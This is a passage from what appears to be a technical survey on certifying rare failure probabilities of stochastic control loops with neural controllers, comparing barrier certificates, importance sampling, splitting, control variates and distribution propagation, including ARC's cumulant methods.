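The function B(x) = exp(8(x² − 1)) gives a much better bound, because it stays close to zero in most of the lane and rises steeply near the edge. It starts at e⁻⁸ = 0.00034, and its expected value rises by at most 0.00024 per step, so the probability of failure is at most 0.0027. Replacing the 8 with another number improves the bound only slightly.

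| Method | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| B(x) = x² | 0.4 |
| B(x) = exp(8(x² − 1)) | 0.003 |
| Backward recursion with ten cells | 0.00065 |
| Union bound from the exact state distributions | 0.00012 |

The better certificate still gives a bound more than 20 times too high because of the formula chosen for it. A certificate can be exact if B may also depend on the number of steps left, since the failure probability V is then itself a certificate with c = 0. The difficulty is finding a function close to V whose conditions one can check.

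Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, also derive the usual conditions as a bound on this recursion. They show that these conditions can be stricter than necessary in unsafe states, and propose weaker ones that give tighter bounds. For continuous time, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that a polynomial certificate exists whenever the system meets its safety requirement with some margin. The theorem assumes that noise acts in every direction and that the safe region has a regular boundary. But the paper's search algorithm requires polynomial dynamics, which rules out ReLU controllers.

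### Training a neural network as a certificate

A neural network can take the place of a hand-written formula. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, train such certificates for systems whose controller is also a neural network. The randomness comes from sensor errors. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a grid of states and simulate several random next steps from each.
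2. Train the certificate network to meet the conditions at these states. An extra penalty applies if its bound is much worse than the failure rate in simulation.
3. Check the conditions for all states, not only those on the grid.
4. If the check fails, add the states where it failed to the training data, make the grid finer and train again.

The simulations help to find a good certificate, but the guarantee comes entirely from the third step. Zhi and colleagues tested the procedure on four standard control problems, using certificates with two hidden layers of 64 units, and it needed three rounds on average. Computing a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever took an average of about 5 minutes for the easiest system and 39 minutes for the slowest, a pole balanced on a cart. The extra penalty improved these lower bounds by 47.5% on average.

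A bound for unlimited time requires c = 0, and it is useless if the system is certain to fail eventually. In the running example, any such certificate would have to be at least 1 everywhere. Zhi and colleagues' lower bounds approached zero as the sensor errors grew, so they also calculated bounds for finite horizons, including the linear bound B(x(0)) + cT.

Another, an exponential bound, is flawed. It assumes that the average of B at the next step is at most B(x)/α + β, and applies this inequality T times to bound the failure probability. In the running example, B(x) = x² meets this condition with α = 4 and β = 0.04. The bound then implies that the failure probability stays below 0.054 over any horizon, but the vehicle is certain to leave its lane eventually.

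The proof fails because B keeps shrinking after a failure, as the vehicle returns to its lane. The inequality therefore limits the chance of being unsafe at step T, not the chance of having been unsafe at any step up to T. The theorem as Zhi and colleagues state it can't hold for α above 1, and a similar counterexample exists with sensor noise and a bounded state space. Their calculated bounds agreed with simulations, but this agreement doesn't repair the proof. The linear bound doesn't have this problem.

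### Checking a certificate everywhere

The condition on the average rise has to hold at infinitely many states. Zhi and colleagues check it only at grid points, but require it to hold there with a margin large enough to cover the states in between. The margin therefore depends on the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the controller and the system.

Checking a certificate this way can take a very fine grid, even though the final answer doesn't use cells. In the running example, the exponential certificate has a slope of up to 16 at the edge of the lane. Capping the certificate at 1 keeps it valid and stops it from getting steeper outside. The loop halves distances, so a state at distance τ from the nearest grid point needs a margin of 16·(1 + 0.5)·τ = 24τ. Keeping this margin below a tenth of c takes about a million grid points across the lane. Using the local slope instead of the steepest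 one would take fewer points, but their number would still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Abate and colleagues instead use an SMT solver, a program that either finds a state violating a logical formula or proves that none exists. Their certificates are tiny ReLU networks, most with one to four units, and the systems are short probabilistic programs without neural controllers. Finding and checking a certificate took an average of about 6 seconds to just over 4 minutes. On some programs, the bounds were much better than those from linear certificates: for a robot moving along a cliff, the bound on the probability of falling was about 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the linear certificate. On the simplest programs, the linear certificates were slightly better and took less than half a second.

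Even a large improvement can leave the bound far from the true probability. In another test, a robot starts at position 10 and moves either 2 back or 1 forward at each step, with equal probability. It fails if it gets past 100 before going below 0. The linear certificate gives a bound of 0.099 and the neural one about 0.027. But φ^(x−100), where φ = 1.618… is the golden ratio, is also a valid certificate, because φ + φ⁻² = 2 keeps its average constant. It shows that the true probability is below 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. The neural certificate has only three ReLU units, so it can't fit such a steep exponential curve.

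To reduce the computation this check needs, the more recent *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) builds the certificate conditions into training for continuous-time systems. On two-dimensional systems, this required far fewer cells than an earlier method, but it still works only up to five dimensions. The paper also trains controllers and certificates together. On all four systems tested, it certified a probability of at least 95% of reaching the goal safely, while every simulated run succeeded.

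*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an alternative by Rickard and colleagues that derives a statistical guarantee from the training samples instead of using a solver. The method scales better and doesn't require a model of the system, but its certificate is valid only with a stated confidence, as in statistical model checking.

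## Can an approximate distribution reduce the simulations needed without weakening the guarantee?

An approximate state distribution is often accurate, but the certified bound on its error is usually too loose for a safety claim. Hybrid methods therefore use the approximation only to decide where to simulate. Simulations of the real closed loop then determine the result, so a bad approximation should waste runs without making the result wrong. These methods work better for estimating a failure probability than for certifying that it is small.

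### Importance sampling

Let z stand for everything random in a run, meaning the starting state and all the disturbances. Let p(z) be its probability density, and let F(z) be 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The failure probability P is the integral of F(z)p(z). Importance sampling draws z from a different density q, called the proposal, under which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

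P = ∫ F(z) · [p(z)/q(z)] · q(z) dz,

which is the average of F(z)·p(z)/q(z) when z comes from q. The method therefore simulates N runs from q, gives each failed run the weight w = p(z)/q(z), adds up the weights and divides by N.

This estimate is unbiased (it equals P on average) for any q that gives a positive density to every possible z that leads to failure. The proposal doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one makes the estimate vary more. Suppose we want the probability that the vehicle in the running example is beyond the right edge of its lane at step 10, which is about 7.5 in a million. We draw the offset from a normal distribution with the correct standard deviation but a different centre.

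| Centre of the proposal | Runs for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain simulation) | 13 million |
| 0.5 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 490 |
| −0.5 | 3 trillion |

All four estimates are unbiased, including the last one, which pushes the vehicle the wrong way.

The weight is easy to calculate even for a black box. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) change only how disturbances are sampled, so the vehicle and the controller contribute the same factors to p and q, and these cancel. The weight is the product of one ratio per time step, the true density of that step's disturbance divided by its density under the proposal.

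### Getting a proposal from a propagated distribution

In the running example, the state distributions show when the vehicle is likely to be outside its lane. The ten one-step probabilities add up to 12.5 in 100,000. We can use them to build a proposal as follows:

1. Pick a step at random, in proportion to its probability of being unsafe.
2. Draw an offset outside the lane for that step.
3. Draw disturbances that lead to this offset, and simulate the loop with them.

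If the linear formula puts the vehicle outside at S of the ten steps, there were S ways to draw that run, so its weight is 0.000125/S. S is nearly always 1, so the weights hardly vary. They never exceed 0.000125, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a sound interval. With 185 runs, the estimate is within about 10% of the failure probability at 95% confidence. Plain simulation needs about 3.2 million runs for the same accuracy.

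This works so well because the linear formula predicts every failure exactly. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, studied robots with linear dynamics, normal noise and linear feedback, so the state distribution also stays normal. After they shifted the noise towards likely collisions, a few hundred simulations per path were enough.

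For nonlinear systems, the propagated distribution only guides the sampling. Schmerling and Pavone (2016), in *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning*, linearized an airplane model with eight state variables and replaced its noise with normally distributed noise. They used this approximation to find the likely ways of hitting an obstacle, built one part of the proposal distribution around each, and then ran the simulations on the nonlinear model. For a path with four likely ways of colliding and a collision probability of 0.4%, fewer than 500 runs gave a usable estimate in one to two seconds. Their algorithm divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This can reduce the variance, but the estimate is then unbiased only in the limit of many runs.

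A learned model can also supply the proposal. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) trains a neural network to imitate a slow simulator and improves it mainly where the current proposal places its samples. On problems with up to 100 random inputs, this was about as accurate as using only the true simulator and needed far fewer runs of it. The true simulator can still produce the final estimate. By contrast, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) applies importance sampling to its imitation of the system, so the weights correct for the proposal but not for errors in the imitation.

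### Missed failure modes

Suppose the proposal for the running example gives no probability to exits on the left. The estimate then includes only exits on the right, so it converges to half the true value, and more runs narrow the interval around that wrong value.

Using a normal distribution, which has a positive density everywhere, restores unbiasedness only in theory. With the proposal centred at 1 in the earlier table, a run lands beyond the left edge about twice in 10¹⁸ tries. Such a run would have a weight in the trillions, and half of the average depends on these runs. In practice nobody ever sees one, and nothing in the observed runs indicates that any are missing.

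Delecki and colleagues observed this failure in an experiment with an inverted pendulum that can fall to either side. They compared their method with a version of the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits the proposal to make failures more common. The cross-entropy proposal pushed the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates were on average 54% too low, with a spread of only five percentage points between repetitions, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the error.

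The paper's own proposal distribution comes from a neural network that takes the current state at each step and returns a normal distribution for the next disturbance. The network can therefore learn to favor disturbances that push a pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning. The table gives the average relative error over ten repetitions of 50,000 simulations each.

| System | Failure probability | Steps | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
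|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.000020 | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.000059 | 100 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.000022 | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 0.000066 | 200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The reference values come from 10 million plain simulations. These would produce only about 200 pendulum failures, so the pendulum reference value has a standard error of about 7%. The state-dependent method is therefore about as accurate on the pendulum as the experiment can measure. However, it doesn't guarantee that it has found every failure mode.

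Approximations of a neural control loop can also miss modes. For example, a proposal distribution based on the unscented transform would not target a controller fault that lies away from the transform's few sigma points.

One precaution is to include a heavy-tailed distribution, which gives more probability to extreme inputs. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, add one to a mixture and reduce its share as the search proceeds. They explain that the usual light-tailed mixtures can become unstable when there are several failure modes, especially if the number is unknown. Their algorithm starts with many components, typically 20, and removes those it doesn't need. It was more accurate and stable than the standard version on test problems from reliability engineering. A heavy tail makes distant failure modes easier to find but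 can't guarantee that the search will find them.

### Which confidence intervals remain sound?

The Clopper-Pearson interval requires results that are either 0 or 1, so it doesn't apply to weighted runs. Janson et al. and Schmerling and Pavone use the usual alternative, an interval based on the standard error estimated from the observed weights. This interval is unsound if rare, very large weights are possible, because a sample without any of them makes the variance look small.

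A sound interval requires a known upper limit on the weights. A *defensive mixture* provides one by drawing a share α of the runs from the specialized proposal and the rest from the true distribution. The mixture's density is then at least (1−α)p(z) everywhere, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1−α). If half the runs come from the true distribution, no weight can exceed 2.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, combine this limit with the empirical Bernstein inequality. With probability at least 1−δ, the failure probability is at most

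Z + √(2V·ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W·ln(2/δ)/(3(N−1)),

where Z is the importance sampling estimate and V is the measured variance of the weighted results. This holds for any number of runs and any specialized proposal, even one that misses a failure mode.

One test of the bound used a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a conventional controller. Its failure probability was about 0.0137. With a million runs and an error probability of one in a million, the bound gave an upper limit of 0.0138 on the failure probability, while plain simulation gave 0.0143. The improvement was clearer in a test of adaptive cruise control, where the car braked less strongly than the designers had assumed and the failures all started in a small region near the edge of the supposedly safe set.

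For very small failure probabilities, though, this bound is worse than the zero-failure rule. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is about 8.6W/N. With half the runs drawn from the true distribution, certifying a failure probability below one in a million would therefore take more than 17 million runs, even if none failed, compared with 3 million under the zero-failure rule.

A better inequality could reduce the 17 million, but no proposal can bring it below the number of simulations that the zero-failure rule requires for a black box. A system might fail only for the values of z that the proposal undersamples most, with a total true probability of ε. The proposal gives these values a probability of at most ε, because it can't make every value more likely. The system would therefore pass N simulations without a failure with probability at least (1−ε)^N. For this to be at most 5%, N has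 to be about 3/ε.

The 185 runs in the running example are consistent with this argument because we knew that every failure had a weight of at most 0.000125. Without such knowledge, importance sampling can make the estimate of a known failure mode much more precise, but it can't rule out an unknown one with fewer runs.

### Excluding safe cases by proof

Knowledge of this kind can come from a sound worst-case or probabilistic bound. Suppose the bound shows that failures can start only from a region R that contains 1% of the initial states by probability. Then

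P = 0.01 × (probability of failure from a random start in R).

To certify that P is below one in a million, it is enough to show that the probability in parentheses is below one in 10,000. By the zero-failure rule, this takes about 30,000 failure-free runs from R instead of 3 million from everywhere. The confidence level is the same, but the result depends on the proof being correct.

The proof can still be used if it leaves some chance of failure. If it shows that the other 99% of starts contribute at most 0.2 in a million to P, the runs from R have to show that R contributes at most the remaining 0.8 in a million, which takes about 37,000 runs.

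The same method can exclude disturbances. In the running example, the vehicle always starts at 0, and its offset is never more than 1.155 times the length of the disturbance vector (the square root of the sum of the squared disturbances). Leaving the lane therefore requires a length above 0.866, and only 4.4% of disturbance vectors are that long. Certifying a failure probability below 0.001 takes about 130 runs using only these vectors, down from 2,995. They can be generated by drawing vectors as usual and discarding the short ones, which require almost no computation because they are not simulated.

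For neural networks, the region methods already produce the necessary proofs. On ACAS Xu network 1-6, Li and colleagues' hull method left at most 1.5% of the input probability undecided or unsafe. If one drew random inputs only from that part, about 4,500 tests without a violation would certify that the violation probability over the whole input distribution is below one in 100,000. Drawing from the whole distribution would require 300,000 tests. This calculation covers a single pass through the network. For a closed loop, one could in principle use the starting states from which Bacci and Parker proved failure impossible, but their proofs cover only seven steps.

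### Splitting

Splitting doesn't change the distribution of the disturbances. It divides the path to failure into stages and restarts simulations from the states that got furthest. If every failing run has to pass through levels 1, 2, …, m in order, the failure probability is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

where p₁ is the probability of reaching level 1 and each later factor is the probability of reaching the next level from the one before. The method estimates each factor by simple counting, then multiplies the results.

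Suppose a one-in-a-million failure consists of six independent stages, each with a probability of 0.1. With n partial runs per stage, the relative variance of each estimated stage probability is 0.9/(0.1n) = 9/n. For small errors, these relative variances add up, so the relative variance of their product is 54/n. A relative standard error of 10% means a relative variance of 0.01, so n is 5,400 and the total is 32,400 partial runs. Plain simulation would need 100 million full runs for the same precision.

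This idealized calculation assumes that every state at a level has the same chance of reaching the next level and that runs in different stages are independent. In practice, many restarted runs may descend from the same few successful ones, so they are correlated. Multiplying the Clopper-Pearson limits from each stage therefore doesn't give a sound bound.

The levels also have to bring the system gradually closer to failure, which isn't always possible. In the running example, a vehicle halfway to the edge of its lane is only about twice as likely to fail within ten steps as one in the centre. Even at the edge, the probability is below 1%, because the controller halves the offset at every step. Most failures need a large final push, so getting from the last level to failure is always rare. Splitting works better for systems that drift towards failure over many steps.

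An *importance function* scores how close each state is to failure, and its values define the levels. Designing one by hand takes experience, so tools derive it automatically, for example by counting how many events separate a state from failure. This count can mislead when timing matters. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backup battery that fails every 9.8 to 12 time units and is repaired within 0.1, and a power grid that fails after 18 to 20 units. The quickest route to a blackout is for the battery to fail twice in quick succession and the grid to fail during the second repair. Whether this can happen depends on the exact times, which the count ignores.

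Their method searches backwards from failure and records which combinations of remaining times can still lead to it. They tested it on a system of four components that fails only if the components break down in a particular order, which has a probability of about 5.2 in 10 million. They gave each method 30 minutes.

| Method | Simulation runs | Estimate per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 5.4 million | 1.8 ± 3.6 |
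| Splitting, counting events only | 321,000 | 7.1 ± 7.0 |
| Splitting with times, searching 10 events back | 335,000 | 4.3 ± 1.4 |
| Splitting with times, searching 22 events back | 152,000 | 11 ± 4.6 |

Plain simulation produced only one failure, so its interval was narrower than it should have been. Calculated from the true failure probability, its typical margin would be about 6, and reducing that to 1.4 would take about 19 times as many runs. The deepest search was slower, and its interval did not contain the true value. These intervals rely on a normal approximation, so they aren't strictly sound. Dengler and colleagues also note that they designed the test system to show the benefit of including times.

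The follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026), adds two improvements. When a run restarts, the method can redraw the remaining times, given how much time has already passed, so that one unlucky draw doesn't determine all the restarted runs. It can also stop any run that provably can't reach failure before the horizon. The result stays unbiased only if the backward search is complete, since otherwise the method might discard runs that would have failed.

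The tests covered two fault trees and a queueing network, with failure probabilities down to 1.7 in 100 million. Redrawing the times helped most on the larger fault tree. Stopping hopeless runs didn't increase the share of runs that reached failure, but it left time for more runs, and the estimates became more precise.

### Control variates

A control variate uses the approximation as a baseline and simulates only the difference. Let F be 1 if the real system fails and H be 1 if an approximate system fails under the same disturbances. If we know the approximate system's failure probability θ, then

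P = θ + average of (F − H).

Runs in which both systems fail or both stay safe contribute nothing to the average, so only runs in which they disagree cause random variation. More generally, one can multiply H and θ by a coefficient chosen to minimize the variance. According to Janson and colleagues, with many runs this reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between F and H.

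Suppose both systems fail in one run in 10,000, and 90% of the real system's failures are also failures of the approximate one. The correlation is then about 0.9, and the variance falls to 19% of its original value, so about a fifth as many runs give the same precision. Reducing the number of runs a hundredfold would require a correlation of about 0.995. Janson and colleagues therefore combine control variates with importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the simulated runs.

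An approximate distribution helps less with certification. The real system's failure probability is at most θ, the approximate system's failure probability, plus the probability that the real system fails while the approximate one stays safe. Showing that this second probability is below one in a million still takes about 3 million runs without such a case. θ must also cover the whole horizon, so the state distributions at individual steps don't give it directly.

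### What has been tried on neural controllers

Importance sampling, splitting and control variates need only a simulator and the distribution of the disturbances, so they should work for neural controllers too. But most of the experiments above used conventional controllers or systems with no controller. In Delecki and colleagues' study, the neural network generates the disturbances, while the pendulum's controller follows fixed rules.

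*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), by Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, is an early paper that applies splitting to neural networks. It estimates how often random changes to an input make a network violate a required property, again for a single pass through the network.

Compositional statistical model checking is a hybrid method that has been tested on a neural driving controller. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) divide a route into a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. They simulate each segment separately and reuse its results for every route that contains it. As in splitting, they calculate the probability for a whole route from a chain of conditional probabilities. A small record carries over any history the requirement depends on,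 such as whether the car has already nearly stopped once.

A car coming off a straight road enters an intersection with a different distribution of states from the one used to simulate the intersection separately. Pomalapally and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling where two segments meet, weighting each run by how likely its starting state is after the previous segment. They don't know the probability densities these weights require, so they estimate them by smoothing the simulated states. The correction is therefore valid only in the limit of many runs, and it can't account for starting states that the separate simulations never covered.

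They tested seven routes and four requirements, which makes 28 combinations, and compared the method with simulating whole routes.

| Simulation time | Average deviation, whole routes | Average deviation, segments |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes each | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Equal total computation | 0.039 | 0.038 |

In the first comparison, the segment method produced 14.6 times as many runs on average. When both methods used the same total computation, the advantage almost disappeared. The benefit comes from running segments in parallel and reusing them for many routes.

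These deviations measure how close each method came to its own estimate from a larger set of runs, so they don't show whether the segment method converges to the right value. The two methods' estimates from the larger sets of runs differed from each other by 0.039 on average and by 0.116 in the worst case, where whole-route simulation gave a probability of 0.310 and the segment method gave 0.426. Sampling error in 1,000 whole-route runs is about 0.03 at 95% confidence, so it doesn't explain the worst case. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the difference to a mismatch between the states where segments join. Errors this large would hide the failure probabilities that matter for a safety certificate, and the test used requirements that the controller often violated.

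## When is tracking distributions cheaper than simulating, and what must be known about the system?

The typical error of a simulation estimate is proportional to 1/√N with N runs, however many state variables the system has. With quantization, placing points at a spacing h along each of n state variables takes about 1/hⁿ points. The error with m points therefore falls roughly as m^(−1/n), so halving it takes 2ⁿ times as many points.

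| State variables | Runs needed to halve the error | Points needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 12 | 4 times | 4,096 times |
| 20 | 4 times | about a million times |

Figueiredo and colleagues prove a version of this for a single step. For n state variables, an evenly spaced grid achieves any accuracy ε with about (C/ε)ⁿ points, where C grows with the Lipschitz constant and the size of the region that holds nearly all the probability. Ten points are enough for a fairly accurate quantization of one normal variable, but a grid with ten positions for each of a quadrotor's 12 variables would need a trillion points.

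The comparison is slightly unfair to quantization, because its error is measured over the whole distribution, while a simulation study estimates a single number. When m points approximate a continuous distribution, the error can't fall faster than m^(−1/n), so simulated states would do no better at that task. Quantization's error for a single number can also fall faster than the table shows. If each point is the average of the states in its cell, and the failure probability varies smoothly with the state, the errors on opposite sides of the point nearly cancel, and the error in the failure probability falls as m^(−2/n). Halving that error takes 4 times as many points with four variables and about 1,000 times as many with 20. The certified Wasserstein bounds don't account for this cancellation.

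### When fewer points are enough

A grid often needs to cover only the state variables that vary most. Suppose that two of four variables have a standard deviation of 1 and the other two have one of 0.01. A ten-by-ten grid over the first two leaves a total error of 0.215, compared with 0.214 if the other two didn't vary at all. The other two start to matter only when the required error gets close to 0.01.

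Contraction helps create this situation, since a loop that strongly contracts some directions leaves little spread in them. It also makes errors from earlier steps fade, but it doesn't change the exponent for the directions that remain spread out.

The water-tank model of Adams and colleagues has four variables, but two of them receive more than 90% of the noise variance. With ten mixture components, the certified radius after 20 steps was 0.400 with 10 points, 0.354 with 100 and 0.325 with 1,000. Adams and colleagues conclude that about 100 points are enough, even for this larger system. But extra points probably help little because the algorithm merges the points into ten groups after every step. This merging is itself a ten-point quantization, and starting with more points doesn't reduce its error.

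Placing points only where there is a lot of probability also reduces the number needed, but it leaves few of them near rare failures.

### Rare failures, long horizons and large networks

The acceptable failure rate differs greatly between applications. For robots that handle objects, *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit of 10⁻⁴ per item. Certifying that limit takes only about 30,000 simulated items, while certifying the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour takes about 3 billion simulated hours.

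The computation needed for simulation grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the failure probability, while the computation needed for a calculation over cells depends mainly on the number of cells. In the running example, the backward recursion with 200 cells came within 10% of the true failure probability. If each cell can lead to every other, ten steps take 200 × 200 × 10 = 400,000 multiplications. Simulation needs about 3.2 million runs of ten steps, or 32 million steps, for the same accuracy. This is about 80 times as much computation if a simulated step takes as much as one multiplication.

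Suppose each additional variable also needs 200 cells, however rare the failures are. The last column shows the failure probability at which both methods need the same amount of computation. Simulation needs less if failures are more frequent than that, and the cell-based method needs less if they are rarer.

| State variables | Cells | Multiplications | Break-even failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
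| 1 | 200 | 400,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 16 billion | 1 in 4 million |
| 3 | 8 million | 640 trillion | 1 in 170 billion |

When splitting and importance sampling work, failures must be rarer before tracking distributions takes less computation than simulating. Refining only some of the cells reduces the computation needed for tracking, so it can take less than simulating even when failures are more common.

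A longer horizon means more computation per run, but it also gives the system more chances to fail. When the horizon grows from ten steps to 100, the running example's failure probability rises to about 0.0015. Estimating it with a relative error of 10% then takes about 26 million simulated steps, compared with 32 million for the ten-step horizon. Propagation over 100 steps takes ten times as much computation as over ten, and its error bound may also grow unless the loop contracts.

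A larger network can favour propagating distributions, because simulation evaluates the network at every step of every run, while a cell method can analyse it once per cell and reuse the result. With two state variables and a network of 100,000 weights, the break-even failure probability would rise from 1 in 4 million to about 1 in 50. This assumes that bounding the network's output over a cell takes no more computation than one evaluation and that the bound is tight. In practice, bounding takes more computation, and the bounds tend to get looser as networks get deeper, which can make certified propagation useless. A larger network also slows simulation but does not make it less precise.

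### Propagating cumulants through wide random networks

Moment matching avoids the exponential growth in points by storing only means and covariances. Cumulants extend this idea to higher orders. The first cumulant of a random number is its mean, the second its variance, and the third the average cubed deviation from the mean, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. With several variables, the second-order cumulants also include covariances, and higher orders describe how three or more variables vary together. All cumulants above the second are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from normal. Adding independent random numbers adds their cumulants.

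When the running example starts at mean 1, the third cumulant after the noiseless update is 0.0027, and adding normal noise leaves it unchanged. An Edgeworth expansion, a standard correction to the normal distribution, uses this value to adjust the tail.

| Information used | Share above 1 | Share above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.034 | 0.00007 |
| Mean, variance and third cumulant | 0.039 | 0.00018 |
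| Exact distribution | 0.039 | 0.00020 |

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated a network's average output for normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.) They used cumulants up to a chosen order K to track the distribution through the whole network.

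The cumulants after a linear layer can be calculated exactly. At an activation function, the algorithm replaces the function with the polynomial that fits it best under a normal distribution with the current mean and variance, then calculates the new cumulants from the old ones. This works because each unit in a wide random layer adds up many small, weakly related contributions, so its input is nearly normal and the higher cumulants are small enough to leave out. Cumulants that involve the same unit several times don't shrink in the same way as the layer gets wider, so the algorithm treats them separately. When it didn't, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

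Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. They used five random sets of weights for each configuration and took the correct averages from about 17 billion samples. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with the same amount of arithmetic for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. Sampling would need that many times more runs to match this accuracy. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. It did poorly on narrow networks, and tracking more cumulants sometimes made the result worse.

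Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed depth, the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the width, provided that the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU. They conjecture that the mean squared error grows at most as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is now the width. The error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time was generally smaller because parts of the code were inefficient.

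In an experiment closer to safety verification, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the average output was the probability that the threshold's input exceeded 3. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, and the algorithm used as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to about 2 in a million, where that many runs would almost never include a value above 3. It remained better than the alternatives down to about 2 in 100 million. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

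### The matching sampling principle

Wu and colleagues, who did their study at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), connect their result to a much broader conjecture by Eric Neyman and colleagues there. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls it the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that every network architecture has an estimator that works from the network's structure and is, on average, at least as accurate as random sampling with the same computing time. The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network, but the explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights. The estimator also can't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

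The argument for the conjecture is that a large deviation from a simple calculation must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 in 49% of cases, although a simple calculation predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would be enough to detect the difference. If the difference isn't a coincidence, it must come from some structure in the circuit, such as two parts using the same inputs, and an explanation could describe that structure. If it is a coincidence and only ten bits matter, the explanation can list those ten, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

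To keep the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question from a family too large for the explanation to list every answer. The requirement that the estimator work from structure still has no formal definition. In a later update, ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem that involves identifying such structure. The basic version of the conjecture is only that a suitable explanation exists, not that anyone can find it. A stronger version requires a second algorithm to build the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as the training.

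The cumulant study is still far from verifying a neural controller. Its networks have random weights, and training creates the kind of structure that the approximation omits. Even for a network with one very wide hidden layer, ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work for arbitrary second-layer weights, because the method may then leave out the largest cumulants.

A closed loop also reuses the same network at every step. ARC considers random recurrent networks, which reuse their weights, much harder than the networks in the study. Ten steps through a controller with four hidden layers amount to 40 layers. If the conjectured growth with depth applied here, the mean squared error could be 10 times as large as for a single step when K = 1, and 10,000 times as large when K = 4. A controller's state also often has only a few variables, so information passes through a narrow bottleneck at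 every step, where the argument from many small contributions fails. Finally, even the threshold experiment estimates the probability of an event at a single output, whereas a failure can occur at any step within the horizon.

### What each method needs to know

Simulation needs the least information about the system. It requires only a program that draws a random starting state, applies random disturbances and reports whether the run was safe. The program can render camera images and pass them to a network with millions of weights, even though nobody could write a usable formula for how the image depends on the vehicle's position, the weather and the light.

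| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Plain simulation | A simulator with random starts and disturbances |
| Importance sampling | Also a formula for how likely each disturbance is |
| Quantization without an error bound | The noise distribution, and a way to run one step from any chosen state |
| Certified quantization | Also a bound on how the loop behaves between the chosen states |

The method in the last row requires the most knowledge of the system. Quantization runs the loop only at selected points, so a black box would be enough to calculate the approximation. But the error bound has to hold for every state in between, and Figueiredo and colleagues calculate it by bound propagation, which requires the weights of every layer.

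Some simulation-based certificates also need this kind of information. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* applies one to a racing car with 7 state variables and an F-16 with 12. The certificate needs a Lipschitz constant and a radius for the ambiguity set, and the paper suggests treating an unknown radius as a tuning parameter. A radius chosen that way may be too small for the set to contain the true distribution, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

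Propagation also needs an explicit starting distribution. Engineers often have only recorded data, which simulation can replay directly. To use propagation, they must first fit a distribution to the data. Fitting can be an advantage if the distribution's form is known. Winer gives the example of a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. Estimating the mean from the data and then calculating the average output gives a smaller error than running every data point through the function and averaging the results, although both errors shrink at the same rate as the data grow. If the true distribution isn't normal, the estimate based on the fitted distribution can converge to the wrong answer.

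He and colleagues prefer sampling for systems such as self-driving cars because a generative model can learn to produce realistic traffic without anyone specifying its transition probabilities. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure how closely such a model matches real traffic.

### Errors that more runs can't reduce

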